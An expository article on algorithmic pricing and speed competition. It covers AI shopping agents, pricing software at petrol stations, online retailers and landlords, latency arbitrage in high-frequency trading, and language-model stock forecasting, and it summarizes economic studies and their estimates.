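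Better models also seem less likely to choose by list position alone. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between hotels. Five small or weak models picked the first option at least 88 percent of the time, whatever it was, while the other 23 took the hotels' features into account. But *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) still found a strong preference for the first option among AI shoppers, and the *Toolflation* buyers chose by list order when they could not tell the tools apart.

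These tests vary the order of a list, so they don't show whether newer models would wait for a better offer. Training may help agents do this. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a selling agent that pursued whichever buyer opened with the highest bid, even if it was only slightly higher, and never found out that another buyer could pay far more. After training, the agent compared the buyers before settling. In one negotiation, the untrained agent sold for 19.00, 25 cents above cost, and the trained one sold for 32.50.

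Even highly capable agents differ in how sensitive they are to price. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found large differences among leading models in how heavily they weigh price and ratings. In Kireyev's test, even the models that chose most consistently differed when given identical options, booking rooms at average prices from $247 to $346 a night. GPT-5.4 had the lowest average, so a hotel whose guests use it can win many bookings by cutting its price. If most guests use a model that puts less weight on price, the same cut wins fewer bookings, and the hotel has more reason to keep its price high.

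## Pricing software in real markets

Most evidence from real markets concerns older pricing software, not language models. Some of these programs follow fixed rules, such as charging a cent less than the cheapest rival, and others use machine learning to adjust their rules. Retailers often run them once a day or once an hour, according to Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms*. Two of the main datasets, on apartment rents and on allergy drugs sold online, end in 2019.

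Researchers also rarely know which firms use the software, so they may have to infer it from how prices behave (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2022, *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*). Even when the adoption date is known, the software's effect is hard to isolate, because a firm may adopt it when its market is already changing.

### Petrol stations in Germany

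Germany requires petrol stations to disclose their prices, so both software and researchers can track what every station charges. Trade publications suggest that AI pricing became widely available there in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, 2024) studied how AI pricing affected competition, but they had no record of which stations had adopted it.

They used the price data to measure how many times a day each station changed its price, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how it responded to crude oil prices and local weather. They then found the week in which each measure changed most sharply. A station counted as an adopter of pricing software if at least two of these sharp changes came within four weeks of each other. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two members of the team, reports that about 20 percent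 of stations met this test. Most of the sharp changes came in the summer of 2017, when software companies were promoting such products.

Adopting pricing software raised stations' margins by about 15 percent on average, but the effect depended on whether a station had rivals and whether those rivals had adopted it too.

| Market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No increase |
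| Two or three stations, only some adopt | No increase |
| Two or three stations, all adopt | Almost 40% higher than where none adopt |

For a station that earns 8 cents a liter, an increase of 40 percent is about 3 cents.

These comparisons count against two harmless explanations. Better demand prediction alone should also have helped stations without rivals, and better tracking of rivals' prices alone should have helped a station that was the only adopter in a two-station market.

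A station might still adopt because of local events that would have raised its margin anyway, such as a new housing estate nearby. To account for this, Assad and colleagues used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a sign that its headquarters supported the software. They then estimated the effect of only the adoption explained by that support. A national brand is unlikely to time its support around events in one town. But the method works only if the support affects margins solely through the software. If headquarters also told its stations to stop starting price wars, that instruction would raise margins only where stations had rivals, which is the pattern in the data.

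The method for identifying adopters has a similar weakness. Two of the four measures describe how a station competes, so a station that began responding faster because of a new manager could count as an adopter. Such changes are unlikely to explain most of the breaks, since the breaks cluster in 2017, but the clustering doesn't prove that any particular station bought the software.

The estimated size of the effect also changed between versions of the study. In a July 2020 draft, Assad and colleagues estimated that margins rose by 12 percent on average, and by nearly 30 percent where both stations in a two-station market adopted. In their September 2020 draft, the estimates were 9 and 28 percent. In all the versions, margins rose, and they rose most where every station adopted.

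It is less clear how the software raised margins. In markets where every station had adopted the software, a station became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price increase. An immediate response removes the reward for cutting prices, as in tacit collusion. But a programmer could have written that response into the software, or one supplier could have coordinated its customers' prices. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems, but Assad and colleagues could not see which product each station used.

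The stations are unlikely to have learned to collude from scratch, as the Q-learning programs did, because that would take far too long at the rate petrol prices change. Clark and Ershov explain that commercial programs first train on past prices, sales and costs, so they need much less time in the market.

### Fast and slow online retailers

Prices can also rise because one retailer reprices faster than the others. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for seven brands of allergy drugs at five large American online retailers from April 2018 to October 2019. The timing of price changes showed how often each retailer's system could update prices.

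| Retailer | When prices change | Price of identical products compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| A | Any hour | |
| B | Any hour | 7% higher |
| C | Once a day, early morning | 10% higher |
| D | Once a week, early Sunday | 28% higher |
| E | Once a week, early Sunday | 33% higher |

The two fastest retailers reacted to the slower ones. In the three days after D changed a product's price on a Sunday, A changed its own price for that product 13 percent more often, and B 34 percent more often, than in weeks when D could have changed the price but did not. Brown and MacKay's comparison helps separate reactions to D from the retailers' normal repricing.

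To see how a difference in speed can raise prices, suppose two kettle shops face the demand in the Calvano simulations, where the competitive price is 1.47. One shop sets its price every Sunday, and the other has software that can respond during the week. The fast shop always charges whatever earns it the most against the slow shop's current price. In Brown and MacKay's model, the slow shop chooses its price *p* to maximize

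$$(1-\alpha)\,\pi(p, r) + \alpha\,\pi(p, R(p))$$

where π is the slow shop's profit, *r* is the fast shop's price at the start of the week, *R(p)* is the fast shop's response to *p*, and α is the weight on sales made after that response. If α is 0, both shops charge 1.47. If the fast shop responds almost instantly, α is close to 1. The slow shop then knows that a higher price will lead its rival to charge more too, and that a lower price will win few customers before the rival cuts its own.

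If the fast shop responds instantly, the slow shop does best by charging 1.64, and the fast shop then charges 1.55. Profit per round rises from 0.22 for each shop to 0.24 for the slow shop and 0.30 for the fast shop. If the fast shop reprices once a day, the slow shop charges 1.61 and the fast shop charges 1.53.

This requires no collusion. The fast shop never passes up a profitable price cut, and the slow shop looks no further ahead than the following Sunday. Prices would be the same even in the market's last week, when threats of later punishment would be useless. As in tacit collusion, the slow shop keeps its price up because it expects a reaction, but here the reaction is just the fast shop's most profitable price at the time.

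In the model, the slow shop would gain from speeding up only if it overtook its rival, which would raise its profit from 0.24 to 0.30. If it only matched its rival's speed, both prices would return to 1.47 and its profit would fall to 0.22. Brown and MacKay conclude that retailers have a reason to choose different speeds.

Brown and MacKay fitted a version of the model to the five retailers and estimate that the retailers' pricing technology raises average prices by 5 percent and profits by 10 percent, and lowers consumer surplus by 4 percent. These estimates are relative to a simulated market in which all five set prices at the same time, so they depend on the model being right. Brown and MacKay did not observe what happened to prices when a retailer became faster.

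The price gaps may also have other causes. In the kettle example, the slow shop charges only 6 percent more, a much smaller gap than those for D and E. Brown and MacKay found that shipping and distribution costs explain little of the difference, but they accept that the retailers' customers may differ. People who shop at a drugstore's website may compare fewer prices.

Prices can rise even further when every retailer's software follows a rule that depends on the others' prices. Brown and MacKay show that simple rules of this kind can support even the monopoly price without punishment. Badly chosen rules can also send prices out of control. One Amazon bookseller's software set the price of a book at 0.9983 times a rival's, while the rival's software set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27 percent, until the book cost nearly 24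 million dollars.

A later theoretical paper, Brown and MacKay's *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, considers a firm that changes prices faster than its rival and commits to a lasting rule instead of choosing its best price each time. By threatening to undercut the rival before it can react, the firm can push it to charge more, even if the rival cares only about current profit. Customers can end up worse off than under full collusion. In simulations, the same result emerged quickly when the rival used a learning rule.

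### Amazon sellers that reset their prices

On Amazon, repricing software first lowered prices. Many sellers there offer the same product, and most sales go to the one offer that Amazon features, usually one of the cheapest. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, the economist Leon Musolff tracked prices before and after sellers started using repricing tools. The sellers cut their prices by 16.93 percent, and market prices fell by 9.67 percent.

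Simple undercutting stops being profitable once rivals do it too, because the price falls to cost. Software companies responded with a strategy called resetting. Suppose two shops sell a kettle that costs them 20 dollars. One shop's program undercuts until the price reaches 22 dollars, then raises its price to 30. The other shop's program is set to undercut by a cent, so it raises its price to 29.99, and the decline begins again. The price now averages about 26 dollars, although neither shop has punished the other.

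Musolff found that when a seller adopted resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4 percent. Such an increase would almost exactly undo the earlier fall. For example, a market price of 30 dollars would drop to 27.10 with the first repricing tools and return to about 30.20 with resetting. However, the two estimates come from different groups of products, so they do not show how prices changed in any one market.

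In Musolff's model, each seller chooses from the limited set of rules that repricing companies offer, and the average price over a cycle equals the monopoly price. Prices could therefore rise a lot if more sellers adopted resetting. But these cycles were still fairly rare in the data, even for products where at least one seller used a repricing tool.

More recent work on Amazon also finds that algorithms can lower prices. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, simulated sellers whose algorithms choose both prices and advertising bids, using Amazon data to make the market realistic. Algorithms can benefit customers in product categories where shoppers compare few products. But prices rise above the competitive level when shoppers compare many, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*.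 The article also reports that shoppers typically scan just 15 products.

Advertising may explain the difference. Where shoppers look at only the first few results, sellers depend heavily on paid placement. If their algorithms bid less for advertising, sellers' costs fall and they can charge less. AI shopping agents that compare more products could therefore make algorithmic collusion more of a problem. But comparison also lowers the competitive price, so customers might still pay less overall.

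Zhao and Berman also found support for the benefit to customers in real Amazon prices. According to Zhao's slides, they measured how closely sellers' prices moved together in each category and inferred from this how much those sellers used algorithms. This is a weak indicator, because prices also move together when sellers share a supplier whose costs change.

### Apartment rents

Landlords can use pricing software to respond faster to demand or, in effect, to set rents together. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tried to separate the two, using data on American apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. They collected adoption dates by hand from conference surveys, press releases and social media, so they did not have to infer adoption from rents. They also recorded which product each management company used. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings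 in their data used pricing software.

If the software only responds faster to demand, buildings that use it should cut rents sooner in a recession and keep more apartments full. If it coordinates landlords, buildings that use it should charge more and have more empty apartments, even in a recession. Coordinated landlords should also be able to charge more as the share of neighboring buildings with the same software grows, because tenants have fewer competing buildings to move to.

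| | In a recession | In a recovery | As more neighbors use the same software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster response to demand | Lower rents, fewer empty apartments | Higher rents, more empty apartments | Rents and occupancy move in the same direction |
| Coordination | Higher rents, more empty apartments | Higher rents, more empty apartments | Rents rise, occupancy falls |
| Data | Lower rents, fewer empty apartments | Higher rents, more empty apartments | Rents rise, occupancy falls |

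The recession data support the idea that buildings using the software adjust rents to demand faster, and their tenants paid less during the downturn. The neighborhood data are harder to explain without coordination. Strong local demand could raise rents where the software is common, but it should also fill apartments. The share of neighbors using a competing product had no statistically significant effect.

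Costs could still explain the neighborhood pattern if they rose most where the software was spreading. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore estimated how renters in ten cities choose between buildings. If one building raises its rent by 1 percent, it typically loses about 3.3 percent of its tenants. If all the professionally managed buildings in the data do so together, they lose only about 1.3 percent, so landlords can gain a lot by raising rents together.

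With these estimates, Calder-Wang and Kim calculated the costs implied by each type of behavior and tested which set was more plausible. For the period before 2017, when RealPage bought its main competitor, they found that joint profit maximization was more plausible among users of the same software, but they found no significant evidence of it between users of different products. The difference in 2019 rents is about 25 dollars a month per apartment, or about 1.3 billion dollars a year across the 4.2 million apartments that use the software.

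The amount is uncertain. Calder-Wang and Kim's slides from the same month give 53 dollars instead of 25. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), estimated the effect of coordination alone at an average of 70 dollars, according to the housing coalition NLIHC. The Council's appendix takes its figures for how tenants respond to rent from a 2024 version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper, so its estimate does not independently confirm theirs. That version gives the losses as 4.8 and 1.9 percent instead of 3.3 and 1.3 percent.

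Landlords may gain less from coordinating when their buildings are nearly full. If neighboring buildings have few empty apartments, they cannot take many tenants from a building that raises its rent, whether or not the landlords coordinate. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue in an article published through PYMNTS that this could explain why the 25-dollar estimate is so small.

The test also cannot show how coordination happened. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the software, and in their slides they describe the result as "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing". In an earlier draft, they noted that the higher rents could also mean that landlords had been setting rents too low before they adopted the software. Pooled rent data could also have affected rents, since better information can change what landlords charge without collusion. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*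 (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for separating this effect from collusion. The distinction also matters in the American lawsuits against RealPage.

### Comparing the field with the laboratory

Market data and Q-learning simulations both suggest that high prices are easier to sustain with few sellers. In Germany, margins rose in markets of two or three stations where all had adopted pricing software, and the price increase Musolff found occurred in markets with fewer than six serious competitors. In the simulations, the collusion index fell as sellers were added. The language-model experiments gave conflicting results on this point.

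The field evidence is mixed on whether one seller's software is enough to raise prices. A German station that adopted pricing software alone did not raise margins, but an Amazon seller that reset its price did. In Brown and MacKay's model, one fast retailer is enough. The results probably differ because of how other sellers respond. A reset works when rivals' software automatically follows the price up, but the German stations did not become more likely to follow increases even when all of them had adopted the software.

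The collusion index is hard to calculate for real markets because researchers rarely know the competitive price. Suppose two petrol stations faced the same demand as the two kettle shops and started at the competitive price. A 40 percent rise in margins would put the index at about 0.61, compared with 0.85 in the Calvano simulations. With four stations, the same rise would put it at 0.26. In both cases, the index would be higher if the stations had started above the competitive price.

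In the laboratory, researchers can force one seller to cut its price and watch how the others respond. Assad and colleagues could observe only the cuts that stations chose to make, and a station might cut its price because of a local event that also affected its rivals. Calder-Wang and Kim used annual rents, which cannot show how landlords responded to one another from week to week.

In experiments with language models, researchers choose the software and its instructions, whereas managers in real markets usually choose from what a supplier offers. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose pricing algorithms. Most changes to how the pricing dashboard presented the choices raised prices, as participants moved toward more cooperative algorithms. Advice from a language model did not raise prices any further. The dashboard results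 suggest that a supplier's default settings could affect prices even if the software does not learn.

None of these studies measured how much firms spent trying to outpace one another. A petrol station's margin is its selling price minus its fuel cost, so it does not show how much of the extra income the station spent on software and data.

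## The speed race in financial trading

Financial trading has the longest record of any market in which nearly all serious competitors have automated, and it shows more clearly than retail markets how much firms spend to outpace one another. In the 1990s, people still handled most trades. Trading in shares, futures, currencies and government bonds is now almost entirely electronic, according to Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. Early automation made trading cheaper, but it also started a race in which firms spend heavily to react a few millionths of a second before their rivals.

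The programs in this race are AI agents in the broad sense, although their tasks are much narrower than a language model's.

### How a quote becomes stale

Most exchanges use a continuous limit order book. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell a certain quantity at a certain price or better, and it stays in the book until someone trades with it or its owner cancels it. The exchange processes messages one at a time, in the order they arrive.

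Suppose a share is worth $10.00. A market maker, a firm that stands ready to both buy and sell, offers to buy 1,000 shares at $9.99 and to sell 1,000 at $10.01. The 2-cent gap between these prices is the spread. Investors pay 1 cent more than the share is worth when they buy and receive 1 cent less when they sell, so the market maker earns half the spread on each share.

The price of a stock index future then jumps in Chicago, and every trading program can calculate that the share is now worth 10.05. The offer to sell at 10.01 is out of date, or stale. The market maker sends a message to cancel it, and nine other firms send orders to buy at 10.01. If the cancellation arrives first, nobody trades. If a buy order arrives first, its sender buys shares worth 10.05 each for 10.01 and gains 40 dollars at the market maker's expense. The other eight buy orders fail, and the exchange tells the market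 maker that its cancellation came too late.

This is latency arbitrage, which traders also call sniping. If all ten firms are equally fast, the market maker has a one in ten chance of winning the race, because it has to beat all nine rivals. With *N* equally fast firms, it loses with probability (*N* − 1)/*N*.

### Why public news creates a prize

In older models of trading, people profit by knowing something that others don't. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) analyzes a market in which nobody has private information. All the trading firms see the same news at the same moment and learn from it exactly what the share is worth. Even then, price competition doesn't push the spread to zero, because a market maker with no spread would earn nothing from investors and would still lose most of the races to cancel its stale quotes before other firms trade on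 them.

The size of the spread follows from comparing the two roles a firm can choose. Let *s* be the spread, $\lambda_I$ the number of investors who arrive per hour, and $\lambda_J$ the number of times per hour that the share's value jumps. If a jump has size *J*, a stale quote is worth *J* − *s*/2 to the firm that snipes it, so only jumps larger than *s*/2 set off a race. The total prize per hour, for each share on offer, is

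$$P = \lambda_J \cdot \Pr\left(J > \tfrac{s}{2}\right) \cdot E\left[J - \tfrac{s}{2} \,\middle|\, J > \tfrac{s}{2}\right]$$

A sniper wins one race in *N* and earns *P*/*N*. The market maker collects half the spread from each investor but loses the other races. Firms can switch between the roles, so both must pay equally well:

$$\lambda_I \frac{s}{2} - \frac{N-1}{N}P = \frac{P}{N}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \lambda_I \frac{s}{2} = P$$

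Investors therefore pay the whole prize through the spread, however many firms are racing. If each firm has to spend *c* per hour on speed to have a chance of winning, new firms enter until *P*/*N* has fallen to *c*. Putting the two results together gives

$$\lambda_I \frac{s}{2} = P = Nc$$

What investors pay, what the racing firms compete for and what those firms spend on speed are all the same amount.

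The share in the example fits these equations if 80 investors arrive each hour, each trading 1,000 shares, and the value jumps by 5 cents 20 times an hour. Investors pay 80 × 10 = 800 dollars an hour. The snipers and the market maker compete for 20 stale quotes an hour worth 40 dollars each, which is also 800 dollars. With ten firms, the market maker collects 800 dollars an hour, loses an average of 720 in races and keeps 80, and each of the nine snipers also earns 80. If speed costs each firm 80 dollars an hour, no firm makes a profit.

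As in the Tullock contest, cheaper technology would not reduce the waste. If the cost of speed fell to 40 dollars an hour, the number of firms would rise to twenty and total spending would still be 800 dollars an hour. Unlike in the Tullock contest, firms enter until their total spending equals the whole prize, so they earn ordinary profits while customers overpay, as with Posner's airlines.

In real markets, some traders have private information, and market makers lose money to them too. Part of the spread covers those losses and would remain even if the speed race ended.

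### Faster reactions, same profits

Budish and colleagues looked for these opportunities in two investments that both follow the S&P 500 index of American shares. One is a futures contract that trades in Chicago, and the other is a fund that trades on exchanges in the New York area. Their prices move almost exactly together over an hour or a minute, but not over a few thousandths of a second, because one price jumps and the other takes a moment to follow. During that moment, a fast firm can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one.

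Between 2005 and 2011, firms got much faster at closing these gaps, so each opportunity lasted less and less time. But the profit per opportunity did not shrink. In a 2023 talk, *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*, Budish said the profits from such trades look like a constant that the race does not compete away.

The model predicts this. When every firm gets faster, a firm needs better equipment to come first, but share values jump as often and as far as before. In the example, the stale quote is worth 40 dollars whether the winner takes it after a tenth of a second or a millionth of a second.

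A speed advantage can disappear quickly. In 2010, Spread Networks spent $300 million on a fiber-optic cable between New York and Chicago. Budish reports that the cable cut the round trip for data from 16 thousandths of a second to 13, but soon became obsolete. Firms have since paid for microwave links, undersea cables, trading programs built directly into hardware, and property next to exchanges or on their roofs.

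Budish and colleagues valued the trade between the S&P 500 future and the fund at about 75 million dollars a year. Hundreds of other pairs offer similar opportunities, such as gold futures and gold funds, or government bonds with slightly different maturities. The simplest case is a single share that trades in several places. American shares trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, so a price change on one can leave stale quotes on the others. Adding up the pairs would not give a reliable total, because researchers can measure only the trades they know about.

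### What failed messages reveal

Aquilina and colleagues used the exchange's own message records to count races without knowing what triggered them. These records include failed attempts to buy or to cancel an order. Ordinary market data record only changes to the order book, so they omit a losing firm's buy order that expires or cancellation that arrives too late.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, where two of the three researchers worked, used its legal powers to get such records from the London Stock Exchange. The records contain 2.2 billion messages about the 350 largest British companies on 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015.

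A group of messages counted as a race if at least two participants acted on the same share at the same price, at least one of them was trying to trade, and some messages succeeded while others failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. Aquilina and colleagues calculated the maximum gap from the time the exchange took to process a message and the fastest reaction in the data. It was usually about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second) and never more than 500.

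The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had come in at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have arrived close enough together to look like a race. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4 percent of races, the loser's message reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers put the winner's message ahead.

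Races in a typical FTSE 100 share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for about 22 percent of its trading volume. The same six firms won 82 percent of the races and lost 87 percent, which fits a contest between rivals of nearly equal speed. Other firms rarely came close enough to be counted as losers.

Market makers did even worse than in the simple model. Buyers or sellers won about 90 percent of races, and the quote's owner canceled first in only 10 percent. In many races, nobody tried to cancel. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that the exchange had already reported the trade by the time the quote's owner realized the quote was stale.

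The six fastest firms made about 80 percent of the successful snipes by value but had posted only 42 percent of the quotes that snipers hit. Slower firms had posted the rest. In an extension of the model, slower firms keep posting quotes because they still break even. In the example, a market maker that spends nothing on speed collects 800 dollars an hour from investors and loses 800 to snipers, because it loses every race. The fast firms also break even after paying for their equipment.

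### From two pounds a race to five billion dollars a year

The average race was worth only about 2 pounds. Race profits came to 0.42 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of all trading, or 0.53 basis points of trading outside races, which is where investors pay for them.

Aquilina and colleagues then estimated how much cheaper trading would be without races. Investors paid market makers an average of about 3.2 basis points per trade, measured from the midpoint between the buying and selling prices. If market makers no longer lost 0.53 basis points to snipers, and competition forced them to pass on the whole saving, the cost would fall by about 17 percent.

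These estimates depend heavily on how close together in time messages must be to count as a race. A short limit misses races between firms with somewhat different equipment, while a long limit may include firms that were reacting to different news.

| Time limit for a race | Share of trading volume | Cost, as a share of all trading | Saving without races | Worldwide prize, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
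| 50 microseconds | 10% | 0.20 basis points | 7% | $2.3 billion |
| Main method, usually about 200 microseconds | 21% | 0.42 basis points | 17% | $4.8 billion |
| 3,000 microseconds | 44% | 0.74 basis points | 42% | $8.4 billion |

The worldwide figures are calculated by applying the London rate to stock exchanges everywhere, with no adjustment for the number of venues in each country or the distances between them. They exclude futures, currencies and bonds. The same method gives about 7 billion dollars for 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile.

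The London records are more than a decade old, but recent papers still rely on them. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), a survey of how trading rules have changed, uses them as its main measurement of the race. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) repeats the estimates of 5 billion dollars and 17 percent.

Newer data show that firms still react within microseconds, but not what they gain from doing so. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) finds orders for Chicago futures arriving within microseconds of each other and treats races as the leading explanation. It cannot confirm this because the exchange's public data leave out failed attempts. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) has the same limitation, but finds that the gaps between events in its data cluster around 29 microseconds. Trading programs take only a few microseconds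 to decide, and the rest is the time messages take to travel to, through and back from the exchange.

Public quotes can show how often opportunities arise. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) counts an opportunity whenever the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices moves more than a cent beyond the previous best quote. For example, if the best quote to sell was 10.01, the method would count an opportunity when the midpoint rose above 10.02. It does not show how many firms tried to take the quote or whether its owner canceled in time.

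Firms also still pay for speed. In September 2025, Finance Magnates reported that the network company McKay Brothers had opened a link between London and Singapore for currency and digital-asset traders, with a round trip of 137 milliseconds. The company says the link is the fastest between the two cities.

### How much harm does the race do?

The author Michael Lewis called the American stock market "rigged", while an industry lobbyist dismissed widespread latency arbitrage as "a myth". Aquilina and colleagues find some support for both views. Speed races cost an investor about 53 pence on 10,000 pounds' worth of share trades, which is too little to affect the investor's retirement, but they cost a fund that trades a billion pounds' worth about 53,000 pounds.

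The 5 billion dollar estimate measures the size of the prize, and it is unclear how much of that firms waste. In the model, they waste all of it, because new firms enter until nobody makes more than an ordinary profit. In London, six firms won most of the races, and they may keep part of the prize if newcomers find it hard to catch up. Some of their spending is also income for others, such as the fees that exchanges charge for fast connections. Investors pay the same amount in each case, but society loses only the part spent on cables, equipment and skilled work with no other use.

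A more fundamental objection is that fast trading makes prices more accurate. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan found that high-frequency traders tend to buy before lasting price rises, sell before lasting falls, and trade against temporary pricing errors. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) sets this evidence against the cost of the arms race. It also cites theoretical work in which fast traders help investors by standing in for a buyer or seller who has not yet arrived.

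These benefits come from fast trading in general, but the race is over the last few microseconds. If the winner of a typical London race had stayed out, the next firm would have traded at the same price 5 to 10 microseconds later. An investment decision is unlikely to depend on that difference. Budish notes that companies report their earnings only about once a quarter, after the market has closed.

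The firms that win most races also do little to help investors find someone to trade with. Four of the six leading London firms took five times as much liquidity in races as they offered. The other two offered more than they took, so the argument that fast firms stand in for absent buyers and sellers fits them better. The argument that speed keeps prices accurate is stronger against remedies that make everyone wait, such as batch auctions, because these could keep news from reaching prices for much longer than a few microseconds.

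### Why the race has lasted

The first firm to reach a stale quote takes all of it, even if it is only a microsecond ahead, so firms always have a reason to become slightly faster. A firm that is already far ahead would have little reason to spend more, but its rivals can buy similar equipment, so its lead rarely lasts.

The chance to profit also recurs, because every new jump in value creates another set of stale quotes. Many other races, such as a race for a patent, end when one firm wins. In the London data, trading volume alone explained about 81 percent of the day-to-day variation in race profits, and profits were also higher on days when prices moved more. Neither volume nor price movement depends on whether the fastest firm reacts in a thousandth of a second or a millionth.

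A firm cannot avoid the cost by staying slow while its rivals speed up. Aldridge describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose only two firms compete for the 800 dollars an hour in the earlier example, and speed costs 300 dollars an hour. The table shows what each firm earns after paying for speed.

| | B stays slow | B buys speed |
|---|---|---|
| A stays slow | A earns 400, B earns 400 | A earns 0, B earns 500 |
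| A buys speed | A earns 500, B earns 0 | A earns 100, B earns 100 |

Each firm earns more by buying speed, whatever the other does, yet both would earn more if neither bought it than if both did. If they agreed to stay slow, they would keep as profit the money they would otherwise spend on speed, but investors would gain nothing. Two equally slow firms would still race for each stale quote, so the spread would still cost investors 800 dollars an hour.

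In some other automated markets, slow firms don't have this incentive to match their rivals' speed. In Brown and MacKay's model, a slow online shop earns less if it matches its rival's speed, but a slow firm on an exchange loses trades to faster ones.

The investors who pay for the speed race also have little reason to fight it. The cost is a fraction of a cent per share, hidden in the spread and divided among millions of them, while the gains go to a few firms with a strong incentive to defend the current rules. Budish compares this to economist Mancur Olson's account of why small groups with a lot at stake often prevail over large groups whose members each lose a little. Exchanges could change the rules themselves, but American stock exchanges earn more than a billion dollars a year from selling speed technology.

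## Markets where the gains went to customers

The automation that led to the speed race also made trading cheaper for ordinary investors. Between early 2001 and the end of 2005, electronic messages about the average large stock on the New York Stock Exchange rose from about 35 a minute to about 250, and the gap between buying and selling prices shrank. The timing alone doesn't prove that algorithms cut the cost of trading, because cheaper trading also attracts algorithms.

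### Automatic quotes in New York

Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2007), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, tested for cause and effect using a change in how the exchange published its quotes. Until 2003, clerks on the trading floor typed in each stock's best prices. The exchange then introduced software that published a new quote whenever the order book changed. Six large stocks switched on January 29, 2003, over 200 more followed in the next two months, and the rest switched on May 27. Between January and May, the researchers could compare stocks that had switched with stocks that had not, which removed the effect of market-wide changes.

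Trading programs could react sooner to the automatic quotes, and message traffic in the most active stocks rose by about 50 percent. Trading large stocks became cheaper. The researchers estimated that a typical increase in algorithmic trading (one standard deviation) brought a large stock's quoted prices about 2.4 basis points closer to the midpoint, when investors were paying about 3.6 basis points per trade. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Applying the same estimate to the larger changes seen over five years gives a saving of 5.8 basis points, which is more than investors were paying in total. Smaller stocks showed no significant effect, but most of them switched to automatic quotes on the last day, which left few stocks to compare them with.

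Investors received only part of the gain. Hendershott and colleagues split the investor's cost on each trade into what the trader who posted the quote kept and what that trader lost when the price moved against them over the next five minutes. These losses fell by more than investors' costs did, so the traders posting quotes kept more. For example, if an investor's cost falls from 4 basis points to 3 and the trader's loss falls from 3 to 1.5, the trader's revenue rises from 1 to 1.5. The researchers suggest this happened because few good algorithms were competing at first, since they take time and money to build.

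These savings are compatible with a wasteful race because they came from a much larger change in speed than the ones firms race for. Under the old system, a new order could wait up to 30 seconds to appear in the published quote. Removing that delay helped quote owners avoid trades at stale prices, so they could charge investors less. Cutting reaction time from ten microseconds to five mostly changes which firm wins. Automation as a whole can therefore save investors far more than the race costs them, even if the latest spending on speed gives them nothing.

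The New York study also mainly measured the algorithms that post and cancel quotes, not the ones that trade against outdated quotes. Hendershott and colleagues warned that investment by both sides could turn into "an unproductive arms race".

### Trading signals that stop working

Investors can also lose an advantage when others copy it. The economists David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff studied what happens after academics publish signals that predict share returns. An early version of the study covered 82 signals from 68 papers, and Fortune (2012) reported that they quickly became less profitable after publication. The 2016 version covered 97 signals. Returns were 26 percent lower after the period covered by the original paper's data, and 58 percent lower after publication.

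A signal that earned 1 percent a month in the original data would have earned 0.74 percent between the end of that data and publication, and 0.42 percent after publication. The first drop may mean the original result was partly luck. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further drop to investors who learned of the signal and traded on it.

Language models have made one such advantage available to almost anyone. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, gave GPT-4 news headlines about 4,123 American companies and asked whether each was good or bad for the share price. When the insurer Cigna dropped its pursuit of its rival Humana, a commercial scoring tool rated the headline positive for Humana, but GPT-4 identified that Humana's shareholders had lost a likely takeover premium. The news came after GPT-4's training data ended, so that data could not have included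 what happened next.

For news released overnight, the test strategy bought shares of companies with good news when the market opened and sold short those with bad news. It earned an average of 0.34 percent a day before trading costs. The table shows its Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk.

| Period | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
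| January to May 2024 | 1.22 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang call the link to the spread of language models suggestive. More than half of the decline had occurred by 2022, and ChatGPT launched only in November of that year, so other causes probably contributed. Few investors could have earned the full return, because trading costs of 0.20 percent per purchase and sale made the strategy unprofitable.

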